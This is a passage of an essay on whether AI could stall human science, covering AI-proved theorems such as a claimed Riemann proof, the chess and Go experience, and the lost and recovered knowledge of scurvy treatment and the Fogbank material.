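People understand exactly what the theorem says and have excellent reasons to believe it, but they know much less about why it is true. Tao writes that, on a very early look, the proof seems to draw on the full power of the Langlands programme, a vast network of links between number theory and other parts of mathematics. Torres cites Aaronson's estimate that extracting the ideas will take years. Mathematicians can at least question Alpöge, who knows what he asked Claude to try.

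### The four-colour theorem and the purpose of a proof

Mathematicians had a milder version of this problem fifty years ago. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They argued by contradiction. If any map needed five colours, there would be a smallest such map. Appel and Haken showed that it would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions, and used a computer to show that none of them could occur in it. No person could check all the computer's work by hand. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that mathematicians who accepted the theorem were relying on something like an experiment.

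William Thurston, a geometer and Fields medallist, explained the controversy differently. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), he wrote that people wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and that the controversy had little to do with doubts about it. He thought such understanding was the purpose of the whole field, so that mathematicians make progress by helping people understand mathematics, and a proof is valuable largely because it does that.

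In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) apply this view to AI. They distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check step by step, from an intelligible proof, whose ideas people can grasp, pass on and use elsewhere. The two usually came together in the past, because nobody could produce an enormously complicated logical proof without first having some of the ideas. AI can now produce a logical proof without an intelligible one. They therefore say OpenAI gave an answer to the Navier–Stokes problem, not a solution. They point out that the Clay Institute wanted a proof because it would give "not only certitude, but also understanding".

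Mathematicians also recognise the opposite failure, an insight published without a complete proof. In 1993, Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn complained that Thurston had done this with a major insight, which could leave other people stuck. A checked proof that nobody understands at least gives mathematicians a result they can build on.

The four-colour theorem is somewhat reassuring, because graph theory has done very well even though nobody could survey the original proof. In the 1990s, another team reduced the number of arrangements to 633, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier finished a version that a computer could check in full, but there is still no proof that a person can comfortably check by hand. However, Appel and Haken understood their strategy and could teach it to others, and they used the computer only to work through the cases. In the Riemann proof, an important part of the strategy came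 from Claude, and people still have to extract it from the code.

### Credit, jobs and the wish to be first

People also do mathematics for recognition, which goes to whoever is first and leads to jobs. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1957 that recognition is the main property a scientist can have in a discovery, because publishing it gives away any other rights to it. Howlett writes that, a few months before the Philadelphia congress, any one of the summer's leading AI results would have earned a young mathematician a prominent publication and a coveted tenure-track post.

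Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) write in *Mathematics of the Future* that a language model can now produce a decent result, and sometimes an excellent one, within an hour and with little or no human help. Suppose a doctoral student chooses a problem that would take her four years and that she has a 50% chance of solving. If there is a 30% chance each year that someone else solves it with AI, the chance that it stays open for four years is 24%, and her chance of solving it first falls to about 12%.

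She could use AI too, but then an employer could learn little about her own ability from the proof. She would also struggle to find a safer problem, because nobody can predict well which problems will stay unsolved. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof around 2035.

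The race also leaves mathematicians less time to explain results. In September, Alpöge and Buckmaster were turning an AI-assisted result about fluids into a readable paper when outside events made them release it far earlier than planned, as Tao (2026) noted on Mastodon. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had been working towards his own proof without AI. Vakil had intended to post it a year later, Torres reports. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in the draft.

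An unexplained answer can also make a problem less useful. On 3 September, Tao (2026) warned that an AI-generated solution could spoil the Navier–Stokes problem as a source of further advances. Engineers and weather forecasters already simulate fluids without the theorem. Much of the problem's value therefore lay in the methods people might invent while trying to solve it. If an AI supplies the answer without the methods, people have less reason to look for them.

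Thurston had a similar effect on the study of foliations (ways of dividing a space into layers). He recalls in his 1994 essay that he proved theorems so quickly that other mathematicians began to leave the subject and advised students to avoid it because he was "cleaning it out", although plenty of good questions remained. Later, he put more effort into helping others understand his work on three-dimensional spaces, and that subject grew. This suggests that researchers can revive a field by explaining it well. But the people who left foliations could move to subjects where Thurston was not working, and mathematicians now may not be able to get away from AI so easily.

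*Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026) describes a spectrum of motives among mathematicians. Some mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that end, while others mainly want to understand and value solving problems as a way to get there. Those who mainly want to solve problems have more to lose if AI solves them. Gowers, a Fields medallist, had a group in Cambridge that was trying to get computers to prove theorems by studying how people do it. Language models now prove interesting theorems without the group's insights, so one of its main motivations has disappeared, but he still thinks the project is interesting and valuable.

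Gowers also remembers trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He started with a case that Euler had settled more than 200 years earlier. He failed, but he discovered facts about sequences that he later understood better because he had found them himself. Children can still learn this way. Most of the problems that students learn from were solved long ago, so AI does not take away their practice by solving famous open problems.

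AI may stall human progress in mathematics by solving students' homework. 정 (2026), in *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다*, quotes Kwon Hyun-woo, a doctoral student in applied mathematics at Brown University. He says that beginners need to struggle with exercises but are now very strongly tempted to use AI, and that a quick answer keeps them from seeing a problem in several ways. This is one student's opinion, but it fits what Shen and Tamkin found among programmers.

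Reports about morale are also mostly personal impressions. Howlett describes anxiety at the July congress, where Tao spoke of "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices". Etingof and Gerovitch say some young people are having second thoughts about going into mathematics. We could learn little even from good enrolment figures for autumn 2026, because most new doctoral students applied before the summer's results.

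### What mathematicians want to protect

On 11 September, Tao and 24 other Fields medallists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They argue that solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight, which mathematicians then discussed and simplified, ideally until students could learn it from a textbook. AI companies that use the same problems as benchmarks can announce an answer and skip this work. The medallists fear that mass-producing true-or-false verdicts "could destroy fertile ground" and interrupt the passing of ideas between mathematicians. They also say that AI could speed up genuine understanding, depending on what the people who control it decide.

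The "misalignment" in their title is between the goals of AI companies and those of mathematicians. Claude gave Alpöge the help he wanted, so it was aligned with his present requests. Any harm would fall on students and colleagues who took no part in the exchange.

More than 7,200 people had signed the declaration by 16 September. At about the same time, a group that included leading mathematicians launched the Association for Human Mathematics. Howlett (2026) reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that the association and the medallists both regard mathematics as a test case for other professions. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the earlier *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which responds to the use of AI in research. Sloman (2026) describes that declaration in *Mathematicians sign declaration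 to rein in AI use* as a proposal for rules to stop AI from overpowering humans in mathematics.

Other mathematicians worry more about AI in general. Forty-two of them, all Fellows of the Royal Society, wrote to its president on 16 September. Green (2026) argues in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* that mathematicians can see for themselves how fast AI is developing and should warn people loudly.

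Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, says more specifically that anyone who proves a theorem should at least explain what they did, which steps needed new ideas and which were already well known. She says OpenAI failed to do this when it spread hundreds of results over 719 files without proper attribution, and that some of them contain errors serious enough to justify retraction.

Critics of the medallists think mathematicians share the blame. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), M. Levent Doğan agrees that understanding matters most, but points out that universities have long judged people by their lists of papers. He finds it strange to build institutions that reward output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. This is a good criticism of the profession, but it does not make the medallists' fear less reasonable.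 If anything, mathematicians who still have to compete on output will find it harder to spend a year explaining a machine's proof.

Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more optimistic in the other response. He argues that standards of understanding have always changed, and that mathematicians routinely use theorems they do not fully understand. For example, the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. On this view, checked machine proofs are just another tool, and people can choose which ones to study more closely.

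Nguyen is right that individual mathematicians use theorems they have not digested, but they can usually find somebody who has. The people who classified the finite simple groups each understood their own part. For much of the Riemann proof, there may be no such person yet. His other example, that nobody regrets letting satellites work out longitude, has the same weakness, since engineers know how satellite navigation works. *The Mathematicians are struggling* (2026), by the economist Joshua Gans, offers a closer comparison. When people could search online, they gave up browsing library shelves, a treasured way of finding unexpected things, and they lost something even though they could live without it.

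Etingof and Gerovitch accept that AI will make a growing share of discoveries and ask what mathematicians should do instead. They want the profession to give up its "ownership culture", in which people compete for priority and publications. Mathematicians would choose and rank questions, interpret what AI finds, repair the existing literature and teach. Since a paper no longer proves its author's ability, employers would judge candidates more by talks, discussions, oral examinations and mentoring. Research groups would combine human thinking with careful checking of AI output, and mathematicians would be free not to use AI.

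They think society would pay for this. Students will still want human teachers, many posts are funded by endowments that universities cannot easily spend on anything else, and governments have long supported pure mathematics with no practical use. These are decent reasons to expect mathematics departments to survive for some time, but weaker reasons to expect the same people to want the jobs. Someone who enjoys explaining might be happier in the new profession, while someone who entered mathematics to solve problems nobody else could would have to find another motive.

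The plan is designed to keep human understanding from halting, but even if it succeeds, human discovery could nearly stop. Etingof and Gerovitch say that people will be needed as interpreters of mathematical culture "even if they take a secondary role in discovering new mathematics".

### Which halt the year's events suggest

Discovery continues, and humans still contribute to it. Alpöge's direction mattered a good deal to the Riemann proof. But some of the other results needed much less guidance, and the human contribution to solving famous problems is probably shrinking.

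Human understanding of mathematics is still growing, but more slowly than what machines can prove. If AI proves a hundred theorems in a year and people come to understand five of them, human knowledge grows by five theorems and the backlog by 95. Mathematicians can now read how a frictionless fluid breaks down, which they could not do at the start of 2026. Human understanding would stop growing only if people stopped working through the backlog, or forgot old mathematics as fast as they learned new mathematics.

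AI could help with that work too. Claude's invariant subspace paper is five pages, so AI proofs can be readable. If AI also became good at explaining long proofs, a student could learn more mathematics than any student before her, provided she still wanted to. The interpreters in Etingof and Gerovitch's plan would then have to compete with AI, as discoverers do now.

A permanent halt would be especially hard to bring about in mathematics, because people need only books, paper and time to restart it, and the machines' proofs would still be there to study. For the halt to last, nearly everyone in each generation would have to decide that mathematics was not worth years of training. We cannot tell from the events of 2026 whether they would, because everyone now trying to understand the Riemann proof began learning mathematics before a machine could have found it.

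## Chess and Go, where people kept playing after machines won

Chess players have lived for almost thirty years with machines that play better than they do. In May 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. By the early 2000s, top players said they could no longer outplay the best programs running on an ordinary PC (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024, *Computers and chess masters*).

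In Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory on a board of 361 points. The best human players stayed ahead of machines until March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, won four games out of five against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. The gap has since grown much wider. Beheim (2025) notes in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* that no human has had an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) above 3,900, while a successor to AlphaGo reached 5,185. By the standard Elo formula, the best human would win about one game in 1,600 against it.

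In July 2026, the top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo, lost to KataGo, a leading Go program, and then beat it twice to win a three-game series (권, 2026, *AI 넘은 申의 한 수*). But he had a head start, which was two stones in the second game. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) reports this handicap and describes his win in that game as the first official win over KataGo by any player.

### Who still plays

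Beheim studied 118,348 Go games between skilled human players from 1600 to 2024, and writes that more people play Go than ever before. The database contains about 2,400 games a year for 1992 to 2015 and about 3,500 a year from 2016 onwards. Some of that increase may come from better record-keeping, but a collapse in serious play would be hard to miss. At least the top professionals can still make a living. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, put the prize money of leading players at more than $100,000.

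Chess has also kept its players. Chess.com announced its 100 millionth member in December 2022, although many of those accounts are surely inactive. Children still work extremely hard at the game. In 1958, Bobby Fischer became a grandmaster (the highest title in chess) at 15, the youngest ever at the time, and his record stood until 1991. By 2024, the record was 12 years and 4 months, held by Abhimanyu Mishra, who was born twelve years after Kasparov lost to Deep Blue. So at least some people will spend their childhood on a difficult skill even though machines have been better at it for their whole lives. Nobody can yet observe whether the same is true of mathematics.

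Other players have lost heart. Lee Sedol retired in November 2019, aged 36, after a 24-year career in which he won 18 international and 32 domestic events (American Go E-Journal, *Lee Sedol retirement reported worldwide*, 2019). He retired because ranking first among humans was not enough for him: "I'm not at the top, even if I become the number one" (CNN Business, 2019). He also disliked how the game had changed. He told MIT Technology Review that he had learned Go as an art, but "if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art" (quoted by smatovic in *Article*, a 2026 post on a computer-chess forum).

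Lee is only one player, and he reached the top before machines could beat him. Younger players chose the profession knowing they would never be the best at it. Those who would have minded most may have chosen other careers, and the participation figures don't include them. Lee has since become more cheerful about AI. In *8 years later*, a piece for Google's blog, he says Go became even more popular in Korea after his defeat (Lee, 2024).

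### Whether people play better

The main study of how AI changed human Go is by Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*. They examined more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021, taking only the first 60 moves of each game. For every position, they had KataGo choose its own move and estimate the chance of winning after that move and after the human's. They then scored the human's decision as:

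quality = 100% − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human's move)

If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the player's gives 52%, the player scores 97%.

To measure novelty, they found the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody had played before. If the first nine moves matched an earlier game but the first ten matched none, the tenth was the novel move. They subtracted its number from 60, so a game with an earlier novel move got a higher score.

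The quality of moves changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. Novelty had been slowly declining, because originality gets harder as the record of past games grows, but it rose sharply at about the same time. Ordinary moves improved by about 0.6 percentage points of winning chance and novel moves by about 1.1. Before AI, a novel move was on average 0.6 points worse than an ordinary one, and afterwards it was less than 0.1 points worse. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so 30 improvements of 0.6 points would add up to about 18 points of winning chance against an opponent who had not improved.

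By this measure, human progress in the early part of Go games had nearly stalled before AI restarted it. In chess, by contrast, Bilalić and colleagues analysed 11.6 million decisions by elite players and found mostly steady improvement over four decades. Neural-network chess programs, which arrived in the late 2010s, had not yet made a significant difference to the best players.

### Principles or memorised answers

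Players could have raised their scores by memorising what the programs do. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- They removed the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice. The remaining moves had still improved.
- They looked at moves 21 to 50. By move 21, 99% of games have reached a sequence nobody has played before, so players can hardly have memorised the best reply. These moves had improved too.
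- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's choices, where a memorised sequence would be useless. Players had become better at these replies.
- They added 600,000 moves from games between AI players to the record, as if these had come before AlphaGo. Human games still became more novel afterwards.

The first test is the weakest, because a player may have memorised the move that KataGo ranks second or that another program ranks first. The later moves are better evidence that players learned something general.

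They seem to have learned it by studying the programs. Bilalić and colleagues describe a natural experiment in which Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new software, did not improve significantly while their peers outside did. The essayist Karlsson points out that the improvement began about 18 months after AlphaGo's victory, when players got an open-source program, Leela Zero, and tools that displayed the moves it was considering. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) likewise concludes that observing an AI's reasoning seems to help people make better decisions. Players had learned much less from losing to AlphaGo or watching it win. In this respect, a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis is more like AlphaGo's victory than like the later tools.

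Good tools don't guarantee learning. In *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, Riedl and Bogert followed 52,000 people on a chess website. Players who asked an AI about their failures improved, while those who asked about their successes got worse. People were far more likely to ask about their successes.

Understanding seems to matter a great deal among top players. *알파고 이후 AI 고도화* (장, 2026) reports a September 2026 conversation in which Lee said that if an AI suggests ten moves, a player who understands three of them can be among the best. He also said that after years of study, professionals had begun to play a distinctly human Go again. He attributed the gap between himself and Shin Jin-seo to AI, and thought he would now need a handicap to play him.

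Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* gives a less flattering picture, in which professionals spend their days replicating KataGo's moves and Shin matches its choice over 37% of the time. But this figure is not much evidence of copying. About 40% of the moves that Shin and colleagues studied matched KataGo's choice, and most of those games were older than AlphaGo. (The two figures may not cover the same parts of a game.)

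Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, looked for a change in style by measuring how strongly the fights on a board depend on one another. They added a stone at random and had KataGo estimate which groups and areas would change hands together. In professional games, this "tension" was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007. It then rose, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and stayed high, close to the level in games between strong programs. Stronger amateurs have less tension in their games than weaker ones, so ordinary improvement alone doesn't explain the rise among professionals.

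Cerioli and colleagues attribute the change to learning from AI and connect its start in 2008 with early programs such as Crazy Stone. The connection to those programs is doubtful, because they were much weaker than professionals, who could learn little from them. Something else, perhaps online play, probably began the change before AI reinforced it. Humans make more errors as the number of fights grows, while the programs' error rates stay low. Players now seek out positions they still handle worse than machines do.

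### Narrower openings

Players have clearly memorised a good deal of the opening. Choi and colleagues studied nearly 70,000 professional Go games from 2003 to 2021 and compared the first eight moves played in a corner. The most popular pattern of the AI era almost never occurred before 2017, but soon accounted for 18.7% of play. Professionals also spent less time on these moves and more on the later game, which they could not prepare for.

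The strongest players converged the most. In 2021, ten patterns made up 66.8% of play among the top tenth of professionals and 52.6% among the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues think this is because an AI does not explain its moves, so only very good players can work out how to follow them up. The best players may also have more to lose by playing a move that a computer rates as inferior.

Other measures of the opening moved differently:

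| Study | What it measured | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Share of the four most common corner patterns | 8–13% | Up to 37% |
| Beheim | Variety in the first two moves of the game | Fell to its lowest point in 2012 | Rose moderately |
| Shin and colleagues | How early a game departs from every earlier game | Later and later | Suddenly earlier |

These results are compatible. Players can combine familiar corner patterns in many ways. And if everyone switches to the same few new patterns, corner play becomes more concentrated, but games still diverge early from those played before the switch. Some of the novelty may therefore have been a one-off effect of the switch, which would fade as games with the new patterns accumulated. Shin and colleagues' data end in 2021, which is too early to tell.

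Beheim's longer history also makes AI look less responsible for uniformity in openings. Openings were most varied after the Second World War, when players belonged to many small communities, and became less varied as these merged into a few large ones, well before AlphaGo. AI's disruption of the first two moves peaked in 2018 and was over within a few years. Programs that taught themselves without human games favoured much the same families of openings as people did.

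Convergence does less damage in Go than it could in science, because a player who finds a good move outside the standard patterns can win with it the same day, whereas a scientist with an unfashionable idea may wait decades to be rewarded for it.

### How far science resembles a game

Go players had a strong reason to learn from AI because tournaments ban machine help during matches. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study could use AI while they worked, and those who let it write the code learned little. Scientists are in a position more like the programmers'. No one forbids a chemist to use the better tool, and a cancer charity that did would be failing patients for the sake of its researchers.

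Chess players also lose nothing when a machine plays well. The world championship still goes to a human, and the result of tomorrow's game is still undecided. Science, however, rewards whoever makes a discovery first, and humans may not always be able to do that before an AI does. When an AI finds the structure of a protein, a biologist who finds the same structure a year later has mostly repeated its work.

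Spectators and sponsors pay for chess and Go because they want to watch people compete, and a game between two stronger machines is a poor substitute. Governments and companies, however, fund research largely because they want the results. If an AI company offered equally good drugs for a tenth of the price, a country that employs ten thousand people to develop drugs would have less reason to keep paying them. Some citizens might pay to keep a few admired scientists at work, as fans do for grandmasters. But Beheim's database contains only 1,852 human players from 2016 to 2024, and the public may not support millions of scientists in the same way.

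Some parts of science resemble a game. A student who works through a known proof gets the same benefit whether or not a machine could do it faster, and so does an amateur who watches variable stars because she enjoys it. Much of pure mathematics is cheap, and some people do it mainly for the pleasure of solving problems. These activities could survive for the same reasons that chess has. Clinical trials and particle accelerators could not survive for those reasons, because they cost far too much to be anyone's hobby, and nobody would enrol patients in a trial just to give doctors practice.

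Human understanding may be easier to preserve than human discovery. Chess fans follow games with an engine's evaluation on the screen, and can learn why a move was bad even if no human would have noticed the mistake. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* looks for concepts that a chess program uses and people lack, so that people can learn them. The equivalent in science would be an AI that taught physicists the ideas behind its results, though physicists would still need a reason to spend years learning them.

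Scientists could try to borrow the rules of games by creating prizes or journals for work done without AI. Such rules would be difficult to enforce because nobody can watch a mathematician for the four years that a hard problem takes, the way a referee watches two players for an afternoon. Shen and Tamkin could not keep people from using AI even during a short experiment. Oral examinations are easier to police, and they could at least give students a reason to know things for themselves, as tournaments do for Go players.

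Chess and Go show that people don't give up a demanding skill, or get worse at it, merely because a machine is better. They are much weaker evidence about a profession that depends on public money and whose products a machine can supply. The survival of chess is a good reason to expect people to keep doing chemistry as a hobby, but a poor reason to expect governments to keep paying for human chemists and their laboratories.

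## How lost knowledge was recovered in the cases of scurvy and Fogbank

If governments stopped paying for human chemists, a later generation might want to train them again. Whether it could would depend on how hard it is to recover lost knowledge. Nobody has yet handed a whole science over to machines, so the best evidence comes from smaller losses. In the nineteenth century, the British navy lost its remedy for scurvy, and in the 1990s, the United States lost the ability to make a material for its nuclear warheads. Both eventually recovered the knowledge.

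### Scurvy

People who go for months without vitamin C develop scurvy. Their gums swell, their teeth loosen, and eventually they die. Most fresh food prevents scurvy, but sailors on long voyages lived on salted meat and biscuit.

*The Conquest of Scurvy* (Lloyd, 1963) quotes a surgeon who recommended lemon juice for scurvy in 1617. In 1747, the naval surgeon James Lind tried six remedies on six pairs of sick sailors, and the pair who ate oranges and lemons were fit for duty within six days. The navy began issuing lemon juice in 1795. According to "Scott and Scurvy" (Idle Words blog, 2010), one naval hospital admitted 1,457 scurvy patients in 1780 and only two in the five years from 1806 to 1810.

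Nobody knew why the juice worked. The BBC's *James Lind* explains that Lind had suggested it was the acid. So when the navy switched in 1860 from Mediterranean lemons to limes from British plantations in the Caribbean, the change looked harmless or even beneficial, because limes are more acidic. But lime juice has about half as much vitamin C. The navy's juice had also stood in open tanks and passed through copper pipes, and air and copper both destroy the vitamin. When researchers tested samples on animals in 1918, many had no effect on scurvy.

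Hardly anyone noticed for fifteen years, because scurvy can take six months to develop and steamships had made voyages so short that few sailors went that long without fresh food. Then, in 1875, George Nares led an expedition towards the North Pole. Two of his men had scurvy within days of leaving the ship by sledge, and half the party was sick within five weeks. Some of the men who stayed on board got it too, although they had never missed their lime juice.

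Doctors now had to explain why lime juice had failed and why Arctic explorers who ate fresh bear meat and no vegetables stayed healthy. Many decided that scurvy was a kind of food poisoning, caused by bacteria in badly preserved meat. This was a reasonable guess, since scientists had recently traced cholera and tuberculosis to bacteria. *The Lime-Juice Ration* (1900), a medical journal article, raised the possibility that lime juice was "a mere fetich" and described an experiment on monkeys. Those that ate meat from a freshly opened tin stayed free of scurvy, while those that ate meat from a tin opened days earlier developed what looked like the disease. A third group ate the stale meat with a daily apple or banana and became less ill. Their milder illness might have been a clue to someone who already suspected a missing nutrient. The article treated the experiment as strong support for the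 tainted-food theory, but not as proof.

Robert Falcon Scott, the Antarctic explorer, relied on this theory. On his 1901 to 1904 expedition, medical staff inspected every tin of food, and his men still got scurvy. Fresh seal meat and home-grown watercress cured them. Scott concluded that the tins must have contained poison in amounts too small to taste. For the next sledge journey he replaced the preserved meat with seal, but he had his men boil it repeatedly to make it lighter, which destroyed the vitamin C.

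By 1900 the navy had lost a remedy for scurvy that would keep on board ship, and doctors could not tell a good remedy from a useless one. Lloyd thinks doctors were by then back where they had been in 1617. This is a little too strong, because *The Lime-Juice Ration* quotes a standard textbook that still recommended fresh vegetables and fruit, which would have worked.

Researchers found an animal in which they could study scurvy partly by luck. In work that BlueSci's *Forgotten Knowledge* dates to 1907, Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich were studying beriberi, another disease of poor diet, in pigeons. They wanted to try a mammal and chose guinea pigs, which are among the few animals that cannot make their own vitamin C. Fed grain, the guinea pigs developed something very like scurvy, so researchers could now test which foods prevented it.

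Lloyd writes that after the First World War, scientists at the Lister Institute in London used the new knowledge and old records to work out what had gone wrong on the polar expeditions. An Arctic expedition that set out in 1850 with lemon juice had stayed almost free of scurvy for two years, while Nares's men, who took lime juice, had suffered badly from it by the end of their first winter. Albert Szent-Györgyi isolated vitamin C in 1932.

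Knowledge about scurvy was lost for 47 years if the guinea pig experiments count as its recovery, or 72 years if the isolation of vitamin C does. For most of that time the failure was obvious, but doctors were investigating the wrong causes.

### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material used in some American nuclear warheads. The government made it in the 1980s, then closed the plant and dismantled nearly all of it. In 2000, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the warheads, needed more Fogbank to refurbish an ageing type. According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the agency had few records of how its predecessors had made the material, and almost everyone with experience of making it had retired or left.

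The NNSA knew this was one of the biggest risks to the programme. It planned to build a new plant and spend two years relearning the process, but the plant opened about a year late. In March 2007, the agency found problems with the final batches. An emergency effort failed to meet the deadline, and the first refurbished warhead was finished in September 2008, a year behind schedule. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million, of which only $22 million went on solving the production problems. The rest paid for developing a substitute and keeping an assembly plant ready while it waited.

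The engineers had reconstructed the process from historical records and, by ordinary standards, improved it. But the improvement had removed a feature of the old process that the finished material depended on, according to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, which draws on an article by the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. The original makers had never documented that this feature mattered. Once the new team learned that it did, they could restore it.

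The navy had made much the same mistake with its limes. In each case people changed part of a working procedure without knowing that the result depended on that part. Better notes from the 1980s might not have helped, because people write down what they think is important. Retired staff might not have known the answer either, though someone who had handled hundreds of good batches might have sensed sooner that the new ones were wrong.

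The NNSA denied that it had forgotten anything. In its reply, reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it admitted only that the retirements "further complicated" the job. The Center blamed poor management rather than a lack of expertise, and Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* concludes that the agency only had to give the work some emphasis. GAO's findings partly support these critics, since the agency had let work at a small test plant lapse when it moved the money to other programmes. But if the agency had still had the knowledge, it would hardly have needed two years set aside to relearn it.

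The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi had predicted trouble of this kind on a larger scale. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995), they argue that bomb designers rely on tacit knowledge, which dies with them if they train no successors. Their best evidence is that Soviet physicists took four years to copy the first American bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build it, even though a spy had given the Soviets a detailed description. (Part of the delay was due to the difficulty of producing plutonium in a country devastated by war.) Britain also took longer, although several of its scientists had worked on the American project. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if everybody stopped designing nuclear weapons for long enough, the weapons would be "uninvented". Their academic version of the argument, *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention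 of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), adds that this is true only in a qualified sense, because people could invent them again.

That qualification matters a great deal to whether a stall would be permanent. Copying the bomb took roughly as long as inventing it. If people lost all the tacit knowledge in science, they would be in roughly the position of those who first acquired it, but with textbooks. Rebuilding might take centuries, but it would not take forever, provided that they wanted science as much as its founders did.

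### What recovery needs

The lost knowledge about scurvy and Fogbank could be recovered because, in both cases, somebody noticed a failure, useful records survived, and trained people were able to run experiments and had a good reason to do so. Not all of these conditions would hold if a reliable AI did the science.

A reliable AI could hide people's ignorance for as long as it kept working, just as steamships hid the weakness of lime juice for fifteen years. Patients would go on getting the right drugs, so no failure would reveal what people didn't know. But people can look for such gaps before a disaster. The NNSA identified its Fogbank problem in 2000, seven years before the faulty batches, by considering what it would need and who could still make it. Similarly, a country could have a few teams try to reproduce important results each year without AI, though it would have to take their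 failures seriously.

An AI would probably keep much better records than people did for scurvy or Fogbank. It could log every detail of every experiment, including details no technician would think to write down, so it might have preserved the step that the Fogbank engineers lacked. But doctors had the evidence from Nares's expedition for decades and drew the wrong conclusion from it. The old records became useful only when researchers knew what to look for.

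Finding people able to experiment would be harder. Holst and Frølich were studying a related disease, not trying to recover the navy's remedy, and had the training and laboratory to follow up a surprising result. The Fogbank engineers could get help from other weapons laboratories and private industry. In both cases, the knowledge was lost from a science that was otherwise growing. If people gave up research in every field, there would be no specialists in related fields to stumble on an answer, so these cases are a poor guide to how fast human science as a whole could recover.

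An AI willing to teach could make up for much of this, as it could for a missing generation of trainees. Beginners could not judge whether the AI was right, but first-year students today can't judge their teachers either, and they learn to by doing their own experiments.

The danger is greater if the AI is wrong about something and everyone has learned from it. Doctors who blamed tainted meat for scurvy had the support of experiments and eminent colleagues, and they correctly predicted that fresh meat would prevent the disease. Researchers working on a different problem showed that the doctors were wrong. If everyone had learned chemistry from one AI, there might be no such researchers to find its mistakes.

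People must have a reason to recover lost knowledge, and this is the condition most likely to fail. With scurvy, the reason was that it killed sailors and explorers, and in the late nineteenth century it also struck the babies of rich families, who drank pasteurised milk that had lost its vitamin C. With Fogbank, the reason was that the US Navy wanted a warhead that couldn't be finished without it. Even so, the NNSA might never have relearned how to make Fogbank. In 2000 the agency considered a cheaper and simpler substitute, but dropped the idea partly because the Navy trusted the original and partly because the agency was confident that it could make Fogbank again. If the substitute had been ready in time, few people would have seen any point in recovering the old process. A reliable AI would be a substitute for human research in general, and patients would have no reason to prefer research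 done by humans.

Anyone who still wanted to learn science out of curiosity would need a place to learn it. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that to make disarmament as irreversible as possible, governments would have to dismantle a whole system of materials, skills and institutions, and change what the weapons mean to people. Governments would have to do this deliberately, but a country that got its science from an AI could do much the same to its own science by accident, as laboratories closed for lack of funds, universities dropped courses that nobody took, and children stopped wanting to be scientists.

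### Could the loss be permanent?

Whether people would recover lost scientific knowledge, and how easily, depends partly on whether the AI keeps working. While it does, people could take up science again fairly easily, using good records and the AI's patient teaching, but they would have little reason to. If it broke down and nobody could repair it, the survivors would have a strong reason to relearn science and would try to, but without the AI's help and perhaps without the records it kept. Recovery would then be slow, and many people might die before it was complete.

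A permanent loss is therefore harder to rule out if the AI never fails. Bostrom remarks that a plateau becomes less likely to last as the period gets longer. A world in which machines keep discovering is not a plateau in his sense, but his reasoning is still useful here. Suppose that in each 30-year generation there is only a 1% chance that enough people take up science to revive it. The chance that this has not happened is about 37% after 3,000 years and less than one in 20,000 after 30,000 years, and even 30,000 years is a very short delay by Bostrom's standards.

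This calculation is too optimistic because it treats each generation as independent of the last. Children who grow up among people with no interest in science will probably have little interest in it, and whatever put off one generation may put off the next. But over thousands of years, a society's interests can change for reasons that have nothing to do with science. A new religion might prize the study of nature, or a small community might refuse to use the AI and need its own doctors. The loss would be permanent only if the chance of a revival were practically zero from the start or kept shrinking towards zero.

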